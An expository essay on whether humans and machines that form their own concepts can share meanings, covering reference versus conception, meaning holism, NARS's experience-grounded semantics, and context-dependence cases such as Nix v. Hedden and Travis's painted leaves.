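# Whether humans and machines that form their own concepts can mean the same things

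## What it takes for two agents to share a meaning

Philosophers of language have long asked whether two agents can mean the same thing by a word, and researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have taken up the question more recently. It arises because people and some machines form their concepts from their own experience, and no two of them have had the same experience. Some writers conclude that no two agents ever share a meaning exactly, while others think that agents share meanings all the time and differ in something else. The answer depends largely on what "meaning" covers, and an ordinary conversation shows that it covers several things.

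Two people can talk about the same man while believing very different things about him. Suppose a scholar who has spent thirty years studying Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, is talking to a student in her first week of a philosophy course. The scholar knows about Leibniz's letters, his calculating machine and his quarrel with Isaac Newton over who invented the calculus. The student knows that Leibniz wore a large wig and thought ours was the best of all possible worlds, and she wrongly believes that he studied under Descartes. When she asks whether Leibniz ever married, the scholar still understands her and can answer that he did not.

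A word is a string of sounds or letters, such as "Leibniz". A concept is a unit in an agent's mind, or in a machine's workings, that the agent uses to sort things and think about them. The scholar and the student each have a concept of Leibniz. The reference of a word or concept is what it picks out in the world, in this case the man himself. An agent's conception is all the beliefs, examples and associations that the agent connects with the concept, including mistaken ones. The scholar's conception of Leibniz is much larger than the student's, but their concepts have the same reference.

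Concepts are easily confused with conceptions, partly because theorists disagree about what a concept is. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and treat almost everything else about them as open to dispute. Some philosophers take concepts to be abstract objects that would exist without any minds, and others take them to be structures of information in the head. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, argue that separating concepts from conceptions removes part of the difficulty. Whatever concepts are, each person has a private understanding of them, or a conception, which can guide what the person infers and does even when it is partial or mistaken. A conception includes both the properties that someone takes to be characteristic of, say, a sport and the things that he or she counts as sports.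 Two people may agree on the properties but disagree about whether darts is a sport. Because people sometimes sort wrongly, the things a person would sort under a concept may differ from the things it refers to.

Two concepts can also be about the same thing without the thinker realising it. Suppose the student once heard in a mathematics class about a Leibniz who devised the notation of the calculus, now hears in philosophy about a Leibniz who wrote on monads, and takes them for two men. She has two concepts of one man and uses the same name for both. Philosophers say that the concepts differ in cognitive significance, meaning that it is not obvious to her that they are about the same thing. A similar difference can arise between speakers. If the scholar remarks that the duke's librarian in Hanover never married, he is speaking of Leibniz, who held that post, but a student who does not know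 this has learned nothing that she could recognise as a fact about Leibniz.

Shared meaning matters for disagreement as well as for understanding. Verdejo's example in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription* is the English chemist John Dalton, who believed that atoms are indivisible. An educated person today believes that they are not. The two understand atoms differently, but they plainly disagree. Verdejo argues that this disagreement can't be explained just by the fact that they are referring to the same things. The Greek names Hesperus and Phosphorus, for the evening star and the morning star, both refer to Venus. Someone who doesn't know this may believe that Hesperus is Hesperus and that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. If only reference counts, those beliefs contradict each other, but nobody would say that the person disagrees with herself. Verdejo concludes that Dalton and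 the modern person must also share a public concept of an atom, which stays the same even though they understand it differently. Other philosophers accept that the two have distinct thoughts and look for another explanation of the disagreement.

### Concepts that an agent builds for itself

A programmer can type into a database that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and every copy of the program will contain the same entry. Agents that build their own concepts start without such an entry. They group the things they encounter, act on those groupings, and revise the ones that fail.

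*The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a review of work on language learning, reports that toddlers already have many concepts when they learn their first words, but the words don't yet fit those concepts. A toddler will call a fox "dog", and only later attend to the details that distinguish the two. Similarly, a child may at first think all women are aunts. *Logical word learning* reproduces this pattern in a computer model that learns kinship words from examples. Within the first five examples, the model applies "uncle" to everyone in the parents' generation, and by the fourteenth, only to the men. Near the thirty-third, its use of the word looks much like an adult's, but several rules still fit the examples, and some of them would give wrong answers for a different set of people. The model needs about 45 examples to settle on the rule that holds generally. Between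 those two points, the model and an adult would agree on every uncle in front of them without having the same concept.

Neural networks can also form groupings that nobody named for them. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) examined a network that other researchers had trained on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, along with what adults said to the child. They recorded which pictures activated each unit of the network, then used a second, far more widely trained network to find the English word that fitted best. One unit responded to rugs, although "rug" never occurred in the speech.

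The labelling method assigns labels too readily, so its results should be read with some caution. It found units for a little under half of the 200 kinds of object in the test pictures, but it also found them for about 28% in an untrained copy of the network with random settings. Ke and colleagues show units whose labels are clearly wrong, so they added a check. They took the unit labelled with a given word, showed the network four pictures, and counted how often the right picture activated that unit most. The network did well on this test, even for words that were not in the speech it had been given. The method takes its labels from a list of some 30,000 English words, so it would miss or misname any grouping that English has no word for.

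In a third kind of system, one can inspect the concepts directly. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a program that draws conclusions from what it has taken in so far, with limited memory and time. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) defines the meaning of the program's terms by the system's own experience. The usual method is to write a description of some part of the world and map each term onto an object in it. Wang objects that this mapping shows what the terms mean to the designer, but not necessarily what they mean to the system, which may have no access to the description. In the simplest version of his definition, all experience consists of statements such as "raven → bird", read as "a raven is a kind of bird". The meaning of a term T then consists of its extension, {x | x → T}, which is everything the system knows to be a kind of T, and its intension, {x | T →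 x}, which is everything the system knows T to be a kind of.

Suppose two copies of the program with identical code both receive "raven → bird" and "bird → animal", but only one receives "penguin → bird". The extension of "bird" then includes "penguin" in only that copy, so by Wang's definition the term differs in meaning between them. His "extension" contains other terms in the system's memory, whereas Durstewitz and Buehler use the same word for things in the world. Wang's "meaning" is therefore closer to a conception than to a reference, and actual birds affect it only through the statements the system has received.

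Concepts of this sort change over time. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book about NARS, explains that the system creates a concept when it encounters a new term or composes one while reasoning, and discards low-priority beliefs when a concept's storage is full. The concept's meaning therefore changes as the system learns and forgets. Human inquiry also changes concepts over the centuries. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of Pluto, which astronomers no longer count as a planet, and the morning and evening stars, which people first took for two objects and later recognized as one.

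### The two parts of conceptual context

People who say that meaning depends on context may mean either of two things by "context". One is the conceptual network, which consists of an agent's other concepts and their links to the one in question. A coffee roaster connects "coffee" with altitude, acidity and the price of green beans, while a six-year-old connects it with grown-ups, mornings and a bitter taste. Their networks differ even when they sit at the same breakfast table and look at the same cup.

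The other is the situation of use, which includes the speaker's task, surroundings, purpose and partner. A colleague who says "We need coffee" at the start of a long meeting is asking for cups of coffee, but in a supermarket she would be asking for a packet, even though her network is the same in both places. Similarly, NARS uses only some of the beliefs linked to a concept when it works on a task, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls these the concept's "current meaning".

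Conceptual context consists of the situation of use and the agent's network of concepts, which cause different problems. A short question ("a cup or a packet?") clears up a mismatch in the situation of use, but no single question will give the six-year-old the roaster's network. Meaning holism is the view that a concept's meaning depends on its links to all, or very many, of the agent's other concepts. This is a claim about the network, so examples of words whose meanings shift from one occasion to the next do not by themselves prove it.

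### Three standards for sharing a meaning

Two agents share a meaning, on the view that requires the least of what is in their heads, when a word refers to the same thing for both. By this standard the scholar and the student share a meaning, however little the student knows. The standard fits externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the agent, namely the world and the linguistic community. The Hesperus case suggests that speakers may also need to be able to tell that they are talking about the same thing.

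A stricter standard requires the same conception. The scholar and the student fail it, and so would any two professors of the subject, since one will have read a letter that the other has not. Applied strictly, it may rule out all sharing between separate agents. Durstewitz and Buehler therefore replace the yes-or-no question with one of degree, asking how far different people's understandings of a given concept converge. Those who think that similar concepts are enough also treat sharing as a matter of degree. Some of them measure representational similarity, which is how closely the pattern of similarities among a set of items for one agent matches the pattern for another.

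The remaining standard depends on what the speakers are trying to do. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from the premise that understanding is never perfect. They propose that people in conversation aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough "for current purposes". In Hu's example, if one agent wants another to buy or pick avocados, a few examples or a short description will usually do, and nobody has to convey the full set of the world's avocados. The student understands enough to fetch the scholar a volume of Leibniz from the shelf, but not enough to help him judge whether a newly found letter is genuine.

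Clark and Brennan's criterion for understanding "well enough" is a belief that the speakers hold about each other, and both may be wrong. *A General Theory of Intelligence* judges success by whether each side achieves its own goals, and allows that a receiver may benefit from a message it interpreted in a way the sender never intended. By that standard, communication can succeed even when the two sides agree poorly on meaning, so completing a task is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems.

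A pair of speakers can meet one of these standards and miss another. Two cashiers at different branches of a supermarket chain might complain to each other online about "the manager". For both, the manager keeps the keys to the safe, counts the tills at night and hates lateness. Their conceptions match closely, but they refer to two different people. This does no harm while they are only complaining, but it would cause a problem if they decided to buy a leaving present together.

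The toddler who sees a fox in the garden and shouts "dog!" is a harder case. If she wanted her father to look at the animal and he does, the word has served its purpose. It is less clear whether the two of them share a reference. One could say that her concept covers foxes as well as dogs, and so differs in reference from his, or that her word refers to dogs, as it does for everyone around her, and she has mistaken a fox for one. Both descriptions fit what happened, so choosing between them takes a theory of what fixes reference.

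Part of the wider dispute turns on the choice of standard, as does the argument over language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, which are trained to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two defences of the claim that these models grasp meanings. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writings it learned from, much as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it. The first defence concerns relations among concepts and the second concerns reference, so either could succeed without the other. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial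 sense, and Mitchell and Krakauer have suggested that the question may have no single answer. Choosing a standard does not settle how far people's conceptions diverge, or whether a machine left to learn by itself ends up with anything like them, but researchers can measure both.

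## The argument that no two agents have the same concept

It is easy to accept that the Leibniz scholar and his student have different conceptions of Leibniz. Some philosophers have defended a stronger claim: the two also have different concepts, as do any two agents, whatever they are thinking about. The argument runs as follows:

1. A concept's links to the agent's other concepts fix what it means.
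2. No two agents have the same links.
3. So no two agents have the same concept.

A link here is a belief or inference that connects one concept with another, such as the inference from "tiger" to "dangerous". The premise about meaning rests on meaning holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) contrasts with two rival views. Atomists hold that each word has its meaning independently of all the others. Molecularists hold that a word's meaning depends on a small group of other words, as "kill" might depend on "cause" and "die".

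The conclusion follows only if holism is strict in two ways. All the links must count towards the meaning, since otherwise two agents might differ only in links that don't matter. Every difference in links must also change the meaning. Some differences might not, just as two students can give different answers and get the same grade even though every answer counts towards it.

### Why links might fix meaning

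The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine supplied the best-known reason, though he was writing about scientific evidence rather than private concepts. Suppose a hiker's thermometer reads 93 degrees in a pan of boiling water. She could give up her belief that water boils at 100 degrees, decide that the thermometer is faulty, or conclude that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The reading conflicts with her beliefs as a group, and she has to choose which one to change. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that we test all statements about the world against experience in this way, "only as a corporate body". People can keep any statement if they change enough of the others, and no statement is immune to revision, even a law of logic.

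Moving from evidence to meaning takes a further step. The logical positivists held that a statement's meaning is the method of confirming it. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that if this is combined with Quine's point that evidence confirms statements only in large groups, it follows that a statement has no meaning apart from its group. Anyone who rejects the positivists' account of meaning can accept what Quine says about evidence without accepting holism about meaning. Quine later called his 1951 wording "needlessly strong", although Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that he never really changed his mind.

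Another reason comes from how people learn a science. A physics student can't learn "force" from a definition in everyday words and then move on to "mass", because no such definitions exist. She picks up the terms together as she learns to solve problems with them. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds the case of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Modern scientists have to learn some of the old language to understand the theory, because no modern term has the role that "principle" had in it. These examples are good evidence that the terms of one theory depend on each other, but they don't show that a term depends on unrelated terms, such as "force" on "tiger".

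Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a representation's meaning is the part it plays in an agent's perception, reasoning and decisions. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) illustrates it with an arrow that joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal" in someone's head. The arrow means "if … then" if it has the right effects on her thinking. When she learns that Felix is a cat, she tends to conclude that he is an animal. When she learns that he isn't an animal, she tends to conclude that he isn't a cat. If she wonders whether he is an animal, she starts by looking for evidence that he is a cat. A gloomy thought may also weaken someone's immune system, but that effect isn't part of the thought's meaning because it has nothing to do with thinking.

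In Block's version, conceptual role is only the part of meaning inside the head, and reference is a separate part. His holism would therefore still allow two speakers' words to refer to the same things.

The theory has to specify which inferences contribute to a word's meaning. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. Most of us would say that they mean the same animal by the word but hold different opinions about it. If the second person doesn't even infer "animal" from "tiger", we might suspect that he means something else by the word. Block asks whether the two cases differ in kind. Many holists think they don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their reasoning: some of a word's inferences belong to its meaning; if some do, all do; so all do. The weak point is the move from some to all, which relies on Quine's claim that nobody has found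 a boundary between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that also depend on the facts.

Block also argues that ordinary learning can change the part of meaning that is inside the head. Imagine twins who grow up in different communities. In one community "grug" means beer and in the other it means whiskey, but at ten neither child knows enough for this to have made any difference. The twins are alike inside, so "grug" means the same thing in both heads. By twelve, one knows that grug is beer and the other knows that it is whiskey, so the meanings in their heads now differ. At least one of those meanings must have changed, although the children only picked up some ordinary information. A critic could reply that finding out which drink a word stands for is hardly ordinary information about the drink. The example is less persuasive if one child merely learns the price of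 grug.

### Why no two agents would have the same links

People's links differ because, as Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) note in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, speakers make mistakes, understand particular words differently and have vocabularies of different sizes. If all links count, a single difference anywhere is enough to make two people's concepts differ, because links form chains. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "squirrel" connects with "animal", "animal" with "koala" and "koala" with "Australia". Someone who reads a new fact about Australia would then very slightly change what she means by "squirrel". By this reasoning, one person's concept wouldn't stay the same from one day to the next.

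The premise about differing links is therefore only as secure as the claim that every link counts toward a concept's meaning. If the meaning of "bird" depended on just two links, such as that birds are animals and that they lay eggs, millions of people could share it, though we would have to ask them to find out whether they do.

Grindrod and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to language models, which build on the idea that words with similar meanings occur near similar words. The simplest models represent a word's meaning as a row of numbers recording how often it occurs near other words. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", while "cat" occurs 48, 4 and 2 times near the same words. A different collection of texts would give different numbers. Current models also adjust a word's numbers to the surrounding sentence,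 but they still start from its pattern of use. If those numbers are the word's meaning, two models trained on different texts will not mean quite the same thing by "dog". Grindrod and colleagues think that communication is still possible because the relations among words remain similar enough.

### Wang's version for a reasoning system

Pei Wang's definition of meaning for NARS makes the argument precise enough to calculate with. Wang calls the relation in statements such as "raven → bird" inheritance. Every term inherits from itself, and if x → y and y → z, then x → z. A term's extension is whatever inherits from it, and its intension is whatever it inherits from.

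Experience is often mixed, so the full version of NARS lets a statement hold to a degree. To work out how far S → P holds, Wang counts two sorts of evidence. Each term in the extension of S counts in favour if it is also in the extension of P, and against if it isn't. Each term in the intension of P counts in favour if it is also in the intension of S, and against if it isn't. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence in favour and w is the total, then

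frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

The constant k, normally 1, stands for the amount of evidence that the near future will bring. Frequency (f) is the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and confidence (c) measures how stable that share would be as new evidence arrives. Suppose someone checks ten ravens and finds that nine are black. Then f is 0.9 and c is 10/11, about 0.91. After a single check, c would have been only 0.5.

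A system with k set to 10 would have a confidence of only 0.5 after the same ten checks. The links that make up a term's meaning carry these values, so two systems could mean slightly different things by "raven" even if they had identical experience.

Meaning also shifts within a single system. NARS has limited memory and time, so it forgets some of a term's links and uses only some of the rest at once. It ranks the links by how useful they have been and how relevant they are to the present task, and it is more likely to use those ranked higher. For example, a system that turns from questions about which birds can fly to questions about what they eat will use different links of "bird". The results of each task also change the ranking, so when a question about flight comes up again, the system may not use the same links as before.

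Wang concludes that understanding between such systems is a matter of degree. His online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, considers versions of NARS that send each other sentences in the program's own language. They share a grammar and rules of meaning, but their terms differ somewhat in meaning because their settings and experience differ. By the book's definition, they would understand each other fully only if each could accurately predict what the other wants from the exchange and what its terms currently mean. Neither can do that once their experience is complex enough.

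Wang thinks people are in the same position. No two have identical conceptual systems, but they live in the same world and can understand one another to various extents. Wang adds in *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience* that meanings are subjective but not arbitrary, because systems that share an environment and communicate will have overlapping experience. The premise that links fix meaning is true of NARS because Wang defined meaning that way. The program is an example of how a system could work with such meanings, but it doesn't show whether human concepts are of that kind.

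### Two systems that learn about birds

Suppose system A has learned that robins are birds, that penguins are birds and that birds are animals. System B has learned that robins are birds, that bats are birds and that birds are flyers. Their relations for "bird" are:

| Relation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| robin → bird | yes | yes |
| penguin → bird | yes | no |
| bat → bird | no | yes |
| bird → animal | yes | no |
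| bird → flyer | no | yes |

Together, the systems have five relations, one of which they share. This leaves out "bird" itself, which belongs to its own extension and intension because every term inherits from itself. The count is only an illustration, not Wang's measure. A serious measure would at least have to account for frequency, confidence and priority.

The mismatch can lead B to a false belief even when A's message is true and B follows its rules correctly. If A sends B the statement "penguin → bird", B combines it with "bird → flyer" and derives "penguin → flyer", which A does not believe. If A had asked only whether a robin is a bird, B would have given the expected answer, and the exchange would not have revealed the difference to either system.

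The example can also be used to test how far a change spreads. Suppose B learns that bats are mammals. By the simplest definition, its "bird" keeps the same meaning, because "mammal" is neither above nor below "bird" in the chain of kinds. That definition is therefore less holistic than the view that changing any term changes all the others. But the full program can also reason by induction. If it treats both statements as certain and k is 1, it would combine "bat → bird" with "bat → mammal" to guess "mammal → bird", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. This bad guess still gives "bird" a new link. More such guesses could carry the change further, until the system ran short of time or memory.

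### Fodor and Lepore's objection

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reversed the argument. They reasoned that because people plainly do share beliefs, a theory that implies nobody can must be wrong about meaning. In *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, Margolis and Laurence (1998) call this instability of meaning perhaps the chief difficulty for holistic theories.

Two people argue about whether dogs make good pets. One accepts the sentence "Dogs make good pets" and the other rejects it, so their links for "dog" and "pet" differ. If every difference in links changes the meaning, the claim one affirms is not the claim the other denies, and they aren't disagreeing. Two people couldn't agree either, because even if both accepted the sentence, they would differ in some other belief about dogs and so accept different claims.

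If the argument is right, a person could not change her own mind either. In Block's example, someone believes that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later gives up the belief, but the claim she now rejects is not quite the one she used to accept. People also could not tell each other anything new, because they would mean the same things only if they already shared all their beliefs.

Fodor and Lepore also object that holism would rule out psychological laws. A psychologist might propose that believing one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin. If no two people have quite the same belief about danger, the law has no single belief to describe. Block replies that laws can be more general. One such law is that people who want a goal and believe some action is required for it will try to perform that action. This can hold even if no two people ever have exactly the same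 goal. He points out that physics has no law about slippery rocks on mountaintops that damage cars below, though such rocks do damage cars.

This is a fair answer about laws, but it doesn't help the two people arguing about dogs. Block also grants that any particular holistic state would occur rarely and briefly, like the complete contents of a computer's memory and hard disk at one moment. Psychology would then rely partly on rough accounts that aren't laws.

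In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore raise a separate difficulty about phrases. The meaning of "pet fish" should come from the meanings of "pet" and "fish". But people infer from "pet fish" that the animal weighs less than three ounces, and they don't infer this from "pet", from "fish" or from the two sets of inferences combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block answers that the inferences from "pet" include "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". The meanings then combine as they should, but only a holist who is willing to count such inferences as part of the meaning of "pet" can give this answer.

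### Accepting the conclusion

A holist can accept that no two people ever mean the same thing, but most also explain why people still seem to agree and disagree. Pessin (1995) argues in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* that holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe in principle but avoids them in practice. People's meanings may be similar enough, or speakers may adjust them as they talk. The bird systems give this some support, since A and B could exchange messages about robins indefinitely without trouble.

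Holism also makes it harder to say that an agent is mistaken. When B derives that penguins fly, A's designer would want to say that B is wrong about birds. But if A and B have different concepts, it is less clear that B is wrong about anything, because "bird → flyer" is part of the definition of B's term "bird". A teacher who corrects a pupil for saying that whales are fish has the same problem, because she assumes that the pupil means the same thing by "fish" as she does.

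Some philosophers in Quine's tradition answer that there has never been a clear distinction between disagreeing with someone and changing the subject. Block notes a dispute over whether this answer solves the problem or just makes meaning useless for science.

### Letting only some links count

Molecularists hold that only some of a concept's links to other concepts determine its meaning, so they need a principled way to say which ones. The traditional proposal is to count only analytic links, which hold by virtue of meaning alone. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would then count, but the one from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment" would not.

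Quine's objection is that nobody has explained what "analytic" means without going in a circle. He found that the best account of synonymy relied on analyticity, so we can't explain why "bachelors are unmarried" is analytic by saying that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Inventing a language and listing its "semantical rules" doesn't help either, because the list shows which sentences someone has put on it but not what makes them analytic. Quine did not know whether "Everything green is extended" was analytic. He thought he understood "green" and "extended" well enough, so he concluded that the problem was with "analytic".

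Holists take this objection to show that, since some links fix meaning and nothing separates them from the rest, all of them do. Fodor and Lepore conclude instead that if Quine is right, conceptual role semantics is false. Boghossian's *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* quotes this conclusion from their book.

Block points out that holists commit a fallacy when they infer that all links fix meaning because no principled line separates those that do from those that don't. There is also no principled line between the number of hairs on a bald man and on a man who isn't bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. This reply leaves molecularism open, but molecularists still have to say what makes some links fix meaning and others not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have grown more hopeful in recent decades about finding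 a workable distinction, though the proposals remain controversial.

Even with a good account of analyticity, there might be too few analytic inferences to fix a term's meaning. Block observes that if only analytic inferences fix meaning, "cat" and "dog" mean the same thing. The inference to "can probably purr" would tell them apart, but it isn't analytic. Jerrold Katz's theory of meaning avoids this by treating "feline" and "canine" as basic terms that need no definition. Conceptual role semantics can't do the same, because it holds that every term's meaning in the head comes from its role.

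Other proposals differ over which links fix a concept. Christopher Peacocke counts the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without needing further reasons, such as the step from "p and q" to "p". This suits "and", but it is harder to find such an inference for "tiger". Paul Horwich counts the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. *Holophobia* counts what an agent's own cognitive system treats as if it were analytic. This requirement is weaker than the one Quine attacked, so it avoids his objection, but two agents may not treat the same links that way. John Dalton might have treated "atoms are indivisible" as beyond question. If that link helped to fix his concept, people today have a different one, so they don't disagree with him about atoms.

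David Lewis's suggestion handles Dalton's case better. As Block describes it, someone has a concept if he or she accepts any two of three inferences. Suppose the three for "atom" are that atoms make up the elements, that they combine to form compounds, and that they are indivisible. Dalton accepts all three and a modern chemist accepts the first two, so they share the concept and can disagree about whether atoms are indivisible. Block notes a drawback, which is that more than one thing may pass this looser test. Someone also still has to choose the three inferences.

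Akeel Bilgrami lets which beliefs count vary with the occasion. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, the only relevant beliefs are that sugar is sweet and has a certain look and texture, and you probably share those. Wang's "current meaning" works similarly, and A and B would use the same link if the question were whether robins are birds. Bilgrami's proposal handles disagreement less well, because the disputed belief is relevant and the speakers don't share it. He can stipulate that only shared beliefs count, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, what people do in a disagreement depends partly on the beliefs this leaves out.

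A holist can also keep all the links and deny that every change in them changes the meaning. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, calls the denied claim the "instability thesis" and argues that the usual objections to holism apply to this thesis, which holists need not accept. Many different sets of links could give the same meaning, just as many different sets of answers can earn the same grade on a test. The arguments against atomism and molecularism don't rule this out, since they show at most that all the links have some bearing on meaning. A moderate holist still has to explain which differences leave a meaning unchanged, and why B's mistake about penguins should be one of them.

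## Cases in which context changes what a word means

Many examples seem to show that one word can mean different things. In some, a single speaker uses a word differently because the situation has changed. In others, two agents use a word differently in the same situation because their conceptual networks differ. Only the second kind directly supports the claim that agents differ in their concepts. A simple check is whether the same speaker would use the word differently if only the situation changed.

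### One speaker in different situations

A customer in a furniture shop asks for one armchair and four chairs. Adrian and Plaza, in *Agent-based agreement over concept meaning using contrast sets*, point out that a minute earlier both he and the seller would have agreed that an armchair is a kind of chair. By that usual meaning, the seller could bring out three armchairs and two chairs without arms, since that makes one armchair and four other chairs. The customer would find this absurd, because by mentioning armchairs separately he has narrowed "chair" to chairs without arms. Most sellers would follow him without noticing. Neither person's beliefs about furniture have changed, and "chair" will probably regain its usual meaning after the sale.

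Adrian and Plaza explain the narrowing with the contrast set, an idea they take from ethnographic studies of how people use words. A contrast set is a group of words that divide a range of things between them, as "hamburger", "hot dog" and "ham and cheese sandwich" divide the menu at a snack bar. Most people count a cheeseburger as a kind of hamburger, but a diner who complains that he got a cheeseburger instead of a hamburger is treating the two words as alternatives.

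Cooks treat "fruit" and "vegetable" as alternatives, but botanists don't. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide which a tomato was under the Tariff Act of 1883, which put a 10% duty on imported vegetables and let fruit in free. Four importers named Nix had brought in tomatoes from the West Indies in 1886, paid the duty under protest and sued the customs collector for the port of New York to get their money back.

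According to the opinion on FindLaw, the importers' lawyer read dictionary definitions aloud and asked two men with thirty years in the business whether the trade used the words in any special sense. The Court concluded from their answers that it did not, so it gave "fruit" and "vegetables" their ordinary meanings and ruled against the importers. It accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, like cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But it said that "in the common language of the people" all of these are vegetables, which people grow in kitchen gardens and usually eat with the main part of dinner, whereas they generally eat fruit as dessert.

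A botanist can call the tomato a fruit in the laboratory and look for it among the vegetables at the shop without changing her beliefs about it, because she is sorting for a different purpose. This dispute could therefore arise without anyone being wrong about tomatoes. The judges had to choose which way of sorting applied to a list of customs duties, and studying tomatoes more closely wouldn't have helped them.

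The philosopher Charles Travis devised a much-discussed example about colour. Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves, and she paints them green. A friend who is decorating a stage set asks whether she has any green leaves, and Pia says, "Yes, the leaves on my tree are green." Her answer seems true. If the friend is instead a botanist who wants to study the chemistry of green leaves, the same answer seems false, even though only the friend's purpose has changed.

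The decorator comes from a version that Nat Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla wrote for an experiment. Hansen explains in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?* that the original story has two weaknesses. Pia says "The leaves are green now" the first time but leaves out "now" the second time, so the wording might account for some of the difference. Travis also tells his readers which answer is right, which may influence them. Hansen and Chemla had seen such an effect with a story by another philosopher, J. L. Austin, about a man who drives over a child's go-cart on his way to quell a riot. Austin judged that the man did it intentionally but not deliberately. When the experimenters reversed this verdict, readers' answers reversed too, and readers who saw no verdict did not side with Austin.

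For the painted leaves, Hansen and Chemla therefore left out the verdict, used the same sentence for both friends and varied the order of the stories. They also tested the opposite answer, "No, the leaves on my tree aren't green." Participants' judgments still shifted as Travis had described, even when the experimenters counted only the first example of each type that a person saw.

In *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz found the same shift when each participant read only one version. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that Pia's claim was true averaged 3.63 for the stage set and 2.52 for the chemistry study. The difference is large, but ratings for the chemistry study varied widely, so some participants must have thought that Pia told the botanist the truth. It's also unclear how far the result extends to other examples. Hansen and Chemla found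 similar shifts in all their colour stories, whereas an earlier study by Ziółkowski found one for the leaves but not for walls, a kettle or apples.

These shifts in meaning are poor evidence that each person has private meanings. On average, readers' judgments moved in the same direction when the botanist replaced the decorator. The furniture seller knows what the customer wants without asking. People could hardly follow each other's shifts so well without having much in common.

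### Two agents in the same situation

Two agents can also disagree about whether to call the same seat a "chair". Adrian and Plaza wrote a pair of programs that start with different contrast sets. One has the words "stool" and "chair" and calls any seat with a back a "chair". The other has "chair" and "armchair" and calls any seat without arms a "chair". They agree on an ordinary chair, but the first calls an armchair a "chair" while the second calls it an "armchair", and the first calls a stool a "stool" while the second calls it a "chair". They disagree because they sort seats differently, not because either has adjusted its words to a purpose, as the customer in the shop did. The disagreement lasts until one program learns a distinction from the other.

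The linguist William Labov found a mixture of the two effects when he asked people to name drawings of vessels of different shapes. They moved from "cup" to "bowl" as the vessels became wider, but the contents mattered too. *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a handout on word meaning from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle, sums up the result by saying that if there is food in it, it's a bowl. One person may therefore give the same vessel two names, depending on what is in it.

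The word "bowl" need not have changed its meaning. If being used for food is part of someone's concept of a bowl, they will classify an empty vessel differently from one full of food while using the same concept. The painted leaves are harder to explain this way, because the leaves don't change between the two conversations.

Labov's participants also differed from one another. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites his work as evidence that what counts as a mug, cup, bowl or vase can vary widely between individuals. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that people disagreed more about unusual vessels than about typical ones. If two people look at the same empty, rather wide vessel and one calls it a cup and the other a bowl, the situation can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both. Their answers are direct evidence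 that they draw the boundary between cups and bowls in different places, though both would probably call an ordinary teacup a cup.

Directions can go wrong for a similar reason. *Ontology, AI, and Human-Machine Teaming*, a blog post by the technology company Galois, describes a driver from the American Midwest whose partner, a New Yorker, said to take "the next left". The driver started to turn at the nearest traffic light, and the partner shouted to go straight on and turn at the intersection after it. The driver later phoned some mutual friends from the partner's home community, who understood "next" much as the partner did. This is only an anecdote, but the friends' answers suggest that the partner had a settled way of using the word and hadn't just misspoken. An instruction to "turn at the next right" could cause the same misunderstanding between a person and a machine.

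The road, the car and the destination were the same for both people, but they applied "next" by different rules. Both could think about the nearest intersection and the one after it, so neither lacked a concept that the other had. They had attached the same word to different concepts, and a sentence of explanation would be enough to clear this up. The case shows that people can use a word differently, but it doesn't show that they think about roads differently.

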